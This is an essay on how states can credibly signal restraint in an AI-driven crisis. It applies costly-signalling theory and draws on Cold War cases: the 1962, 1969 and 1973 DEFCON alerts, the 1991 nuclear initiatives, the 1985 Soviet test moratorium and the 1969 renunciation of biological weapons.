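# Signalling restraint in an AI crisis: what Cold War nuclear alert levels teach when rivals cannot see each other's AI capabilities

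## What makes a signal of restraint believable?

A state signals restraint when it tries to convince a rival that it has chosen not to use, build or ready something that would threaten that rival. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could do this by lowering the alert level of their nuclear forces, because each side's intelligence services could watch at least some of the other's bombers, missiles and crews. States with advanced AI face the same problem, but their rivals have much less to observe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what happens if foreign governments come to fear that American AI will bring a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals without fearing retaliation. Those governments might then consider a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.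 Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but the fear of one could be enough to start a war.

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a dispute over an island. A leads in AI and is training its largest model yet. B's government thinks the finished model might let A disarm B, and its generals have drawn up a plan to bomb A's data centres. To reduce the tension, A halts the training and tells B so. B has little to go on except A's word. Its satellites show the same buildings as the day before, and B can't tell from the images whether the training has stopped, is still running, or has moved to a site B has never found.

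Compute is the chips, power and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Running a finished model to do work is called inference. Developers can often use the same chips for training and inference, so a busy data centre doesn't prove that a training run is under way. They also save the weights at intervals during training, so A could stop a run on Monday and resume from the saved copy a month later. B also has to worry about systems it has never heard of. Patell and Guest think that ruling those out might require outsiders to track large amounts of compute across the whole country.

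### Cheap talk, costly signals and hidden types

Political scientists call a dispute like this one crisis bargaining. Each state makes demands backed by the threat of force, then decides whether to give way, hold out or attack, without knowing everything about the other. The sender's hidden information is called its type. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2004), the type is how much a state values the disputed territory, which largely determines its resolve, or willingness to fight for it. For restraint, the relevant type is whether A would exploit B once it could. Patell and Guest's model has two types, restrained and aggressive. A knows its own type, but B can only assign a probability to each.

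A's announcement is cheap talk, meaning A can make it just as easily whether it is true or false. Slantchev explains that if a threat could make an opponent back down through words alone, every leader would make it, resolved or not, so the opponent would have no reason to believe it. Reassurance has the same problem, because A would be just as keen to announce a halt if it planned to exploit B. Cheap talk can still convey something, depending on how far the two sides' interests conflict, and Patell and Guest count steady diplomacy as noisy evidence about intentions. But it is especially weak between two states close to war, because their interests conflict so sharply.

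A costly signal is an act that a sender with the opposite intention would find too expensive to copy. Call that other sender the deceiver. The act separates the two types when both of these hold:

cost to the restrained sender ≤ its gain if B believes it

cost to the deceiver > its gain if B believes it

A signal of restraint is believable when a restrained sender would send it but a deceiver would not. Suppose either type of A gains 10 if B believes it is restrained, because that belief prevents the attack. If A halts the run, it loses 4 in business if it is restrained, but 15 if it is deceiving, because the deceiver's whole plan depended on the model. Only the restrained A halts, so B can relax. If A can restart the run in secret, the deceiver's loss drops to perhaps 1, both types halt, and B learns nothing from the halt. Game theorists call the first case a separating equilibrium, because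 the types act differently, and the second a pooling equilibrium, because they act alike.

So a very costly act can still fail as a signal if both types would take it. Slantchev quotes the political scientist James Fearon, who wrote that mobilising an army conveys information only if it carries a cost "that affects low-resolve more than high-resolve states".

Real signals rarely sort senders this cleanly, and they may not have to. In Patell and Guest's model a preventive war is bad for B, and exploitation by A is worse. With those payoffs, B does better to hold off as long as

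chance that A is a deceiver × loss from exploitation ≤ cost of war.

As an illustration, suppose exploitation would be three times as bad for B as war. B would then do better to attack only if the chance that A is a deceiver were above one in three. If B starts at one in two, and thinks nine in ten restrained governments would halt visibly but only three in ten deceivers would, then seeing a halt should lower its estimate to one in four, below the threshold. Much of Patell and Guest's optimism rests on the idea that a signal may keep B from attacking even if it leaves B with real doubts.

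### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for a leader to make a signal costly: sinking costs and tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. These two properties can combine in four ways, so the theory was missing two kinds of cost.

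| | Bill is the same whatever the sender does next | Bill depends on what the sender does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Sender pays later | Instalment costs | Tying hands |

Sunk costs cannot be recovered, whatever happens later. Burning money is the textbook case, and Slantchev suggests that military exercises far from any likely war zone come close. A government ties its hands when it makes a public promise and will lose face with voters or allies if it breaks it. If it keeps the promise, it loses nothing. Instalment costs are those the sender has committed itself to keep paying. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, where upkeep alone might come to about $260 million a year. Reducible costs are paid up front but can be partly recovered later. A state that builds bomb shelters pays for them now, but the shelters reduce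 its losses if it goes to war.

Nearly all of this theory was developed to explain signals of resolve, which make a threat believable by making it worse for the sender to back down. A signal of restraint has to make it worse for the sender to attack. Patell and Guest adapt reducible costs to do this. A could place assets in escrow, then recover them if it left B alone and forfeit them if it didn't. Sunk costs work poorly as signals of restraint, because a deceiver has at least as much reason to incur them as an honest sender.

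CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has sorted AI measures into the same four categories. Public commitments to test models count as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs. Tools that account for the chips in data centres are instalment costs, and spending on more interpretable models, whose workings are easier to inspect, is a reducible cost.

Quek tested how people react to each kind in four experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017, in which the signal's cost was zero, low or high. With sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a costless one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs raised credibility even at the low level. The participants were members of the public taking part online, so the results are weak evidence of how a cabinet would react to intelligence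 reports during a crisis. However, Quek points to other research in which elites responded to costly signals much as the public did.

Most real signals mix several kinds of cost. Troop mobilisation is the standard example of a sunk cost, and Slantchev's model makes it easy to see what that label leaves out. Leave aside any advantage from striking first, and let a state spend an amount *m* on mobilising. Its two options then come to:

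backing down = −*m*

fighting = (own forces ÷ all forces) × value of the prize − cost of fighting − *m*

The −*m* appears in both lines, so it is sunk and can't affect the choice between them. But *m* also buys the state's own forces, which appear only in the second line. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and fighting brings losses of 60. With armies of equal size, the state has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50, less than the losses, so it would rather back down. With three times its rival's forces, the chance is worth 75 and it would rather fight, so mobilising has tied its hands. Slantchev also finds that two states can each mobilise enough to be willing to fight but not enough to make the other back down, and they then go to war even though neither has any doubt left about the other.

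### The DEFCON scale

Raising a nuclear alert resembles mobilisation in that it costs money, wears out crews and makes the force readier to fight. The American alert scale dates from 1 November 1959. Before then, each US command had used its own readiness conditions, which could have caused great confusion in an emergency, according to a declassified history by NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replaced them with five common defence conditions, or DEFCONs. The scale runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 on the brink of war, as Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* explains. Nuclear forces were usually at level 4, according to Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*.

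The alert system began as an internal administrative tool, but presidents and their advisers also wanted foreign governments to notice alerts. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) describes American leaders putting forces on alert almost routinely, ostensibly to deter adversaries or support diplomacy.

The physical meaning of each alert level is clearest for Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and land-based missiles. Even on an ordinary day, many of its aircraft stood loaded with nuclear weapons. In November 1957 its chief told the press that bombers were waiting at the ends of runways with crews ready to take off within 15 minutes, according to the command's official history, *Strategic Air Command* (1991). By July 1961 half the command's bombers and tankers were on this kind of ground alert. The best source for the steps above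 that baseline is a 1964 checklist from one of the command's wings, which is the subject of the National Security Archive's *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019). The right-hand column below draws on that publication, and the general definitions come from the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*.

| DEFCON | General definition | What changed at bomber and missile bases |
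| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Normal peacetime readiness | Nothing beyond routine |
| 4 | Normal readiness, with more intelligence work and tighter security | Staff prepared for a possible move to 3 |
| 3 | Readiness above normal | Battle staffs assembled; aircraft stayed within four hours' flight of base; crews worked round the clock to bring more missiles onto alert; airborne command posts took off |
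| 2 | Further increase, short of the maximum | Staff returned from leave; most other flying stopped so that crews could ready the whole bomber force; officers handed out routes and targets |
| 1 | Maximum readiness | Bomber crews started their engines, shut them down and stayed aboard; missile crews took their places at the launch consoles |

Some of these steps were large. According to Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, the command had 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles ready at DEFCON 2 in October 1962, with 65 armed bombers in the air at any moment. Other steps took place in a small underground room, where no satellite could have seen them. Bruce Blair, a missile officer in Montana during the DEFCON 3 alert of October 1973, told Smithsonian magazine that the officers checked that the blast doors were shut, took the launch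 keys and code cards out of their safes and laid them on the console.

Going down the scale undoes the same work. Airborne bombers land, crews go back to training and leave, and aircraft that had scattered to other airfields fly home. It can take a while. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, has Strategic Air Command staying at DEFCON 2 until 21 November 1962, its dispersed B-47 bombers getting back on the 24th and the command reaching DEFCON 4 on the 27th. (The command's own history puts the return to normal at 20 November.)

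Lowering the alert meets the separation condition fairly well, because a state about to launch a surprise attack gives up part of its head start, while a state with no such plan has no head start to lose. It doesn't meet the condition perfectly, because the alert force also existed to get bombers off the ground before an enemy could destroy them, so even a peaceful state makes itself more vulnerable. Lowering the alert is also reversible. During the 1973 alert, the pilot Ed MacNeil got a telephone call at home in New Hampshire at 1:30 in the morning, and his bomber was ready for war seventeen hours later, at 6:30 that evening. This is only one aircraft on one day, but it suggests that a rival gained most of a day's warning when a bomber came off alert, provided the rival could see the reloading start.

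## What did nuclear alert levels tell the other side?

Historians can check how Moscow read several American alerts because both governments have released some of the orders, intelligence reports and private messages from the time. The alerts of 1962, 1969 and 1973 are worth comparing because the United States raised the readiness of its nuclear forces each time but explained its reasons to Moscow much more fully in some cases than in others. The 1962 crisis was also the only time it clearly used the end of the alert as a signal too.

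### Cuba, October to November 1962

President Kennedy announced on television on 22 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile bases in Cuba, and Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2 that week. Norris records that Moscow responded on 23 October by publicly announcing that it was keeping on soldiers due for release from its rocket forces, air defences and submarine fleet, cancelling all leave and raising the readiness of all its troops. Marshal Andrei Grechko also told the armies of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Eastern Europe, to prepare. However, Kramer (1995) finds in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that the alliance's alert had only symbolic effect.

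Historians still know little about how ready Soviet nuclear forces were. Burr and Kimball conclude that Soviet forces never reached as high an alert level as American forces. The Soviet Union also had far fewer weapons to display. Norris counts about 42 Soviet missiles able to reach the United States and 160 long-range bombers, against some 3,500 American weapons that could have been used in a fully prepared attack.

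American readiness kept rising after the crisis had begun to ease. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, but Norris dates the peak of the American build-up to the following week, with 182 long-range missiles ready on 3 November and 2,962 nuclear weapons ready across Strategic Air Command on 4 November. Pacific Command, which had loaded its quick-reaction aircraft with nuclear weapons on 22 October, kept them loaded only until 1 November. The number of ready missiles had fluctuated throughout with maintenance and the supply of liquid oxygen propellant, and it later fell to 150. Anyone in Moscow who could have counted those missiles would have seen readiness fall before Kennedy had decided to lower it.

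At 5 p.m. on 20 November, an hour before a press conference, the American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson gave a message from Kennedy to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. In the Soviet translation, which the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces, Kennedy had "ordered a lower state of alert for the US armed forces" and was returning the air squadrons called up during the crisis to reserve. Thompson made clear that the alert being lowered was the one introduced at the start of the crisis over Cuba.

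By then it was 21 November in Moscow, and later that day the Soviet Union announced seven steps to reduce its own readiness. The first returned its strategic rocket troops from full combat readiness to normal training. The Warsaw Pact cancelled its alert the same day. Strategic Air Command did not return to DEFCON 4 until 27 November, so the Soviet Union had about a week to compare Kennedy's message with what American bombers were doing.

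This is the best Cold War example of two rivals lowering their alerts together, but the lower alerts probably did more to confirm the settlement of their main dispute than to bring it about. At the press conference, Kennedy announced that Khrushchev had also agreed to remove the Soviet bombers from Cuba and that the United States was lifting its naval blockade.

Alert levels also didn't account for some of the most dangerous weapons. Soviet ships had brought 158 nuclear warheads to Cuba by 23 October, according to Norris, while Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, believed that none had arrived. Some were for short-range weapons that the United States had not detected. For about ten days after agreeing to withdraw the larger missiles, Khrushchev still planned to leave these weapons on the island. Soviet crews loaded them onto a ship only on 30 November, so they were still in Cuba,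 and still undetected, when both sides lowered their alerts on 20 and 21 November.

### The secret alert of October 1969

Seven years later, President Nixon ordered an alert that he wanted Moscow, but not the public, to notice. Burr and Kimball think he was trying to worry the Soviet Union into pressing its ally North Vietnam to make concessions in the Vietnam War. They connect the alert to his "madman theory", the idea that a leader can get more out of diplomacy by threatening extraordinary force.

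On 11 October, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird sent Nixon a plan for actions he described as "discernible to the Soviets but not threatening" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Test of U.S. Military Readiness*, 1969). From 13 October, Strategic Air Command would suspend its training flights and put as many aircraft as it could back on alert. Other commands would start two days later, so that American readiness seemed to be building. The Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean would restrict its radio and other emissions to suggest unusual activity. Burr and Kimball add that American warships shadowed Soviet merchant ships bound for North Vietnam, and that nuclear-armed bombers flew 18-hour sorties over northern Alaska towards the end of the alert.

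Laird also assured Nixon that the first steps would need no extra money, no consultation with allies and no cuts to essential missions. This made the alert easy to order but weak evidence that Nixon would escalate in Vietnam, because a president with no intention of escalating could have ordered it just as easily. Commanders had orders to raise readiness without changing the DEFCON. Spokesmen were to tell any reporters who asked that the forces were merely testing their readiness.

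Under the plan, the stand-down would last until American intelligence saw that Moscow had noticed, and everything would return to normal by 25 October at the latest. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency kept a special watch for Soviet, Chinese and Warsaw Pact reactions. Two weeks in, the CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969) listed the few unusual movements the agencies had found, nearly all of which analysts could explain as something other than a reaction.

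One of these movements came less than two hours after Strategic Air Command's stand-down began and seemed confined to the Far East, so the analysts doubted that it was a reaction. China had gone on alert around 20 October, but that was the day it opened border talks with the Soviet Union. On the 21st two Soviet missile ships in the Red Sea turned round and headed for Somalia. Three American ships were already on their way there, an assassin had killed the Somali president the week before, and a coup took place on the 21st itself. The Soviets also knew about a separate exercise, High Heels, which had begun a day after the alert. Only one activity seemed clearly related to the alert, and the analysts thought even that might have had another cause. They found no general Soviet alert and no mention of the American one in Soviet news or diplomacy.

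So the CIA could tell that Moscow hadn't reacted much, but not whether it had noticed the alert. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* lists three possible explanations: the Soviets missed the alert, didn't care, or had less influence over North Vietnam than Nixon believed. Burr and Kimball favour the last, and add that an alert without a crisis may have looked pointless or not credible.

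Nobody has found a private message telling Moscow what the 1969 alert was for. Nixon kept its purpose even from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. State Department historians later had access to the whole classified record and still couldn't explain the alert definitively, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Soviet analysts, who had only the movements of ships and aircraft as evidence, had much less chance of working out its purpose.

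In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri (2003) judge that the alert was dangerous as well as ineffective. Military officers fought some of Nixon's orders, carried out many only in part, and interpreted others more vigorously in ways that suited their own organisations. Sagan and Suri therefore call the operation "loosely coupled" to what the president had ordered. This matters for signalling because a rival sees what the forces do, including whatever commanders have added or left out, and cannot tell which part the president intended.

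Scott Sagan wrote about the difficulty of managing alerts long before the records of 1969 came to light, for example in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985). During the Cuban crisis of 1962, Norris writes, events took place that neither leader knew about or controlled. Strategic Air Command prepared nine missiles at a test and training base in California for emergency launch and assigned them targets in the Soviet Union and its allies. Soviet participants say the general in Cuba had authority to use short-range nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow. Khrushchev withdrew that authority after Kennedy's speech. Norris thinks the danger would have been greater later in the Cold War, when the two arsenals were closer in size and each side's forces reacted more directly to the other's. Each side's sensible precautions could then have prompted more from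 the other until neither government was in control.

### The overnight alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By 24 October, Israeli troops had cut off Egypt's Third Army and were still advancing despite a UN ceasefire. That evening the Soviet embassy in Washington delivered a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. He proposed that the two superpowers intervene together, and warned that Moscow might otherwise act alone.

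Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, met other senior officials at 10:40 p.m., and within about an hour they had decided on DEFCON 3. The National Security Archive reports that 99.5 per cent of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert. According to Smithsonian Magazine, crews on Guam loaded B-52 bombers with nuclear weapons.

Nixon was not at the meeting. In his memoirs, as quoted by the Nixon Foundation, he recalled thinking that "we needed action, even the shock of a military alert". Kissinger said that Nixon had gone to bed and that his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, refused to wake him. Burr and Kimball say Nixon was drunk.

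Word of the DEFCON 3 alert spread from military units to reporters (Burr 2009), although Kissinger had expected it to stay secret. Soviet intelligence reported the change very soon after the order went out, though he had doubted that Soviet leaders would notice it quickly enough. The evidence for the Soviet report comes from Victor Israelyan, then head of a department in the Soviet Foreign Ministry, who described the day twenty years later in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*.

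Dobrynin, still the ambassador, heard about the alert on American radio. In *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig*, Dobrynin (1973) complained that Kissinger and his deputy had telephoned him almost hourly for half the night to ask that Moscow do nothing until Nixon had replied to Brezhnev, but had not told him about the alert. Nixon's letter, which arrived at about six in the morning, didn't mention it either.

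Dobrynin had to supply an explanation for the alert himself. In *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, Dobrynin (1973) told Moscow that the White House was stirring up drama to distract people from Israel's conduct and from Watergate, the scandal threatening Nixon's presidency. He suggested publicly asking Washington for its reasons, and thought it important that the Soviet Union not appear to have given way under pressure.

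#### The Politburo debate

The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met that day in the Kremlin. Israelyan, who was in the room, remembered the meeting starting at 11:30, but Brezhnev was still on his way there. Brezhnev's secretaries logged one session from 12:45 to 15:45 and another from 17:30 to 19:00 (*Leonid Brezhnev's Daily Schedule, 20-29 October 1973*, 1973). Allowing for the time difference, the first session began about six hours after Kissinger's group had settled on DEFCON 3, and Nixon's letter reached the embassy only after that session had started.

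In Israelyan's account, Brezhnev couldn't understand how the Americans had found a threat in his letter, since he had meant to stress joint action. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, thought the Soviet Union should answer mobilisation with mobilisation. Grechko, now defence minister, wanted to call up 50,000 to 70,000 men and send Soviet troops to occupy the Golan Heights in order to save Syria. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, replied that sending troops would mean a confrontation with the United States, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea outright. Even Grechko admitted that the army had done nothing to prepare for immediate action.

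Then Brezhnev asked, "What about not giving any response to the American nuclear alert?" He thought Nixon had become too nervous and needed time to cool down. Most of the Politburo welcomed the idea. They took the alert as evidence of Nixon's state of mind, although by most accounts he had slept through the decision.

Brezhnev didn't mention the alert in his reply to Nixon, which Dobrynin (1973) copied out in full in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*. Brezhnev wrote that Moscow had sent 70 observers to Cairo and was ready for them to work with American ones. Kissinger was visibly pleased, and told Dobrynin that he had hoped for such a reply but hadn't been completely sure of getting it.

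Soviet news media also kept quiet about the alert for two days. FBIS (1973), the American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, found the first explicit Soviet acknowledgement early on 27 October, a few hours after Nixon had defended the alert at a press conference. The Soviet news agency then called the American justifications "absurd".

#### What Moscow had intended

Israelyan argues that the alert prevented nothing, because the Soviet general staff had no plan to intervene and the Politburo never approved one. He says its main result was to delay Brezhnev's speech to a peace congress by a day. On 19 October, before the alert, CIA analysts had judged that transport and supply demands virtually ruled out sending a large Soviet ground force to the Middle East, at least in the short run (CIA 1973). Burr and Kimball call Brezhnev's warning a bluff and the American response an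 overreaction.

Soviet documents released since then suggest Brezhnev was more dangerous than he had seemed, but no better prepared. *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* (Radchenko, 2018) argues that the Soviets managed the crisis badly, whereas Americans had long believed they were trying to undercut American influence. Brezhnev was worn out and addicted to sleeping pills when he wrote his letter at a hunting lodge. Radchenko reports that he also asked the Politburo to consider stationing a naval force off Tel Aviv and letting Egypt fire Soviet-supplied rockets deep into Israel, but his colleagues quietly dropped both ideas.

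Washington had its own reason to take the letter seriously. The alert followed intelligence that the Soviet Union was delivering nuclear weapons to Egypt by ship, according to declassified CIA papers reported by the news agency JTA.

Even after the crisis, American analysts thought the Kremlin was more orderly than Radchenko describes. *Brezhnev's Political Position in the Wake of the Middle East War*, an assessment from December 1973, says Brezhnev carefully coordinated every Soviet move with his senior colleagues. Yet his secretaries' log for 24 October, the day of the letter, places him at the lodge and records no conversation with those colleagues. The log may be incomplete, and the assessment also mentions friction in the leadership. Still, the Americans had chosen a signal to influence leaders whose condition they didn't know.

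Israelyan is probably right that the alert didn't stop an invasion, since his account and the CIA's evidence on logistics both support this. But he may go too far in treating the alert as almost irrelevant. Radchenko thinks DEFCON 3 sobered Brezhnev, and it could have helped the colleagues who wanted to drop Brezhnev's riskier ideas, though the documents don't show that it did.

The alert ended less clearly than the one in 1962. According to Burr, declassified cables that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs sent on 25, 28 and 31 October refer to DEFCON 3 and to changes in alert status, which suggests that forces returned to normal in stages over several days.

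### What made the channel work

On 26 October 1973, Haig told Dobrynin that he had opposed dramatizing the alert publicly. He said that the United States had previously done such things without advertising them, and "whoever needed to know" in the Soviet Union had found out and drawn conclusions. He added that the Soviet Union did the same and Washington understood. Haig was describing a private channel in which each side learned about the other's intentions from the activity of its forces. He may have made this arrangement sound neater than it was, because he was trying to calm an angry ambassador.

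The quick detection of the 1973 alert supports Haig on the first requirement, that the rival can observe the activity. The 1969 alert shows that being observable isn't enough. The alert's aircraft, ships and radio silence gave Moscow plenty to observe, but so did exercises and regional crises in the same two weeks.

To recognise a signal, the rival also has to know what normal readiness looks like. Dobrynin evidently did in 1973. His first report on the radio news described American forces as moving to the initial, lower stage of readiness, so within hours he could tell that the alert was far short of preparation for war. In 1969 the United States raised readiness without changing the DEFCON, which deprived the Soviets of the easiest comparison with normal.

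A private explanation seems to have mattered a good deal, although the evidence comes mostly from one case in which none was given. Dobrynin told Haig that if Nixon had really felt threatened, he should have said so in his letter and warned that he would have to begin military preparations unless Moscow removed the threat. The two governments had a direct line for this purpose. In another *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (1973), from 4 November, Dobrynin reports Kissinger admitting that the White House had made a significant mistake by rushing into the alert and should have contacted Brezhnev first. Kissinger wanted to repair relations, so he had good reason to tell Dobrynin what he wanted to hear. Dobrynin seems to have suspected this, since he answered that good words from the White House weren't enough and that Moscow needed concrete actions.

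Washington gave no explanation, and Soviet officials settled on an unflattering one of their own. Four days after the alert, Andropov (1973), in *Personal Letter from the Head of the KGB, Yurii Andropov*, still linked American behaviour in the crisis to Watergate. He also suspected the Americans and Israelis of dragging out the ceasefire talks to exhaust Brezhnev. His letter doesn't mention the alert, so he doesn't seem to have found it worth discussing, even if Kissinger had meant it to show resolve.

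The case for lowering an alert slowly and visibly rests almost entirely on 1962, when Moscow could check Kennedy's message by watching the bombers return over the following week. Dobrynin's notes of 26 October and 4 November 1973 discuss the raising of that year's alert at length but don't mention its lowering. One success, which came alongside a wider settlement, is weak evidence for a general rule. It does fit the theory of costly signals, because a message that the rival can check over several days is harder to fake than one it has to take on trust. The 1991 decision to take American bombers off alert offers another test.

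The clearest act of restraint in 1973 was Brezhnev's decision not to mobilise. Grechko's proposed call-up would have been hard to hide, and a government about to send an army to the Middle East would have needed something like it, so its absence was a sign that Moscow was not about to send one. On 4 November Kissinger told Dobrynin that Brezhnev's nerves had been stronger than Nixon's. The signal was incomplete, since both navies went on building up in the area. Not mobilising also hurt Brezhnev's prestige, much as Dobrynin had feared. FBIS found that Chinese news reports were portraying him as timidly giving ground, and one of them repeated a French newspaper's question about whether he would now suffer the same fate as Khrushchev after Cuba.

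## What happened when the restraint was hard to see?

Brezhnev's restraint in October 1973 was fairly easy to check, but many acts of restraint are much harder for a rival to check. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, compares three occasions on which one superpower gave something up without waiting for a treaty: the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985 and the nuclear cuts that President George H. W. Bush began in 1991. The other side could check the test halt quite well, the 1991 cuts only in part, and the biological decision hardly at all.

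### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced on television that the United States would take all its long-range bombers off alert, along with the land-based missiles it was going to scrap under START, the arms treaty it had signed with the Soviet Union that July. He would also destroy all ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms meant for the battlefield, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush planned to do this whatever Moscow did, but he invited the Soviets to take similar steps.

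Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, answered on television eight days later. He took Soviet heavy bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert, sent the bombers' weapons to depots, and promised to destroy or store most of the same kinds of tactical weapon.

Each side could check the other's bombers, much as Moscow had after Kennedy lowered the alert in 1962, but nobody could count the tactical warheads, many of which would fit in the back of a truck. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, note that the two governments promised to cut their stocks by certain fractions without saying how large the stocks were, and set up no inspections. They also turned out to disagree about what they had promised. Both had pledged to move some weapons into "central storage", which the Americans took to mean depots far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the weapons.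 The Russians took it to mean any depot under the defence ministry's nuclear custodians, including some at naval bases.

Russia later announced that it had cut the Soviet tactical stock by 75 per cent. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* cites an estimate that the stock held between 15,000 and 21,700 weapons in 1991, so a cut of that size would leave between 3,750 and about 5,400. The difference is as large as the entire American tactical stock in 2001, estimated at 1,670. The American figures were inconsistent too. Washington had pledged to scrap its whole stock of 850 warheads for the Lance missile, but by 1997 it had dismantled 1,170.

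Even so, the exchange led to very large cuts. Sokov and Potter credit it with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons, more than any treaty has achieved, while Corin puts the number at perhaps 17,000. But in October 2004 Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by the promises, and in 2018 its foreign ministry called them "fully relevant".

Gorbachev responded quickly to cuts he could only partly check, and few of the reasons Bidgood and Revill give for this have to do with evidence. Relations were already good, and both countries had largely finished a round of building new weapons. The Soviet Union was running out of money, and one official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save it about 11 billion roubles. Bush had also handled the announcement carefully. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev that morning, and Bush telephoned him before going on television.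 Even so, according to the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, many senior Soviet officials doubted that the offer was genuine and had to be persuaded.

Both governments also wanted to keep Soviet nuclear weapons under control. In August a group of Soviet officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and Bush's advisers worried about who would control the weapons if the country broke up. Moscow was worried too, and had already begun to bring tactical weapons back from the outlying republics. Critics therefore argue that the initiatives only publicised what would have happened anyway. Corin quotes Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, as saying that the weapons Moscow promised to dismantle were going to become obsolete. If he is right, Moscow gave up little by making the promises, and a state with bad intentions could have made them too.

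### The test moratorium of 1985

Six years earlier, Gorbachev had made a promise that the United States could check far better, but Washington refused to match it. On 28 July 1985 he wrote to President Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until 1 January, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He renewed the halt several times and ended it only after an American test in February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in those 19 months.

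Seismometers in other countries can detect all but the smallest underground nuclear explosions. In 1986 the Soviet government even let a group of American scientists set up instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan.

In his main public objection, Reagan took it for granted that the Soviet tests had stopped. He told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so a joint halt would prevent the United States from catching up. Some of his officials believed that Moscow had run unusually many tests just beforehand. A country that has just completed a series of tests loses little by pausing, whatever its intentions, so the Americans could easily see the halt but thought Moscow had given up little by it.

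The United States would also have given up more by joining in. Reagan had begun a large programme of new nuclear weapons in 1981, and he wanted to protect the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for missile defences. His officials suspected that Gorbachev's real aim was to hold these programmes back. Their suspicion had some basis, since a Soviet paper written before the 1986 Reykjavik summit explained how limits on testing could constrain American work on directed-energy and space weapons.

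Past experience also counted against Gorbachev. Khrushchev had halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1958 and resumed them in 1961. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, recalled that many of Reagan's officials were determined "never to be taken in again". Seismometers could not help them predict whether the Soviet Union would be testing again a year later.

The way Gorbachev announced the halt made matters worse. He sent Reagan a private letter one day and told the world the next, and the White House took this as evidence that he was playing to the public. Reagan's staff had been preparing an invitation for Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. They rushed it out to reporters just before Gorbachev's announcement, and the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed it as a distraction.

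The moratorium may have done more good later. Soviet and American experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing, and full negotiations followed. In 1988 the two countries carried out a joint experiment in measuring tests, and in 1990 two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of nuclear explosions came into force. Bidgood and Revill cite the scholar Alan Collins, who thinks that Gorbachev began to wear down Western distrust by keeping to the moratorium while the United States continued testing. He may be right, but Gorbachev was making many other concessions in those years, so it is hard to tell how much this one contributed.

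### The renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969, a month after his secret nuclear alert, President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. Bidgood and Revill found no sign that he had warned Moscow privately.

The United States then made some effort to show that it meant this. In July 1971 it began destroying its stocks and converting its weapons plants, with wide press coverage. It also invited the Soviet health minister to visit one of the converted sites, and he agreed. Bidgood and Revill call this demonstrative verification, in which a party unilaterally offers evidence of its own restraint. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, think Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers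 were certainly following these events.

But Moscow had no good way to check what American scientists did next. Nixon had openly kept the defensive research going. A laboratory developing an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax, and much of its equipment would look the same if it were making a weapon. A visit to one converted plant also could not reveal what was happening at plants Moscow did not know about.

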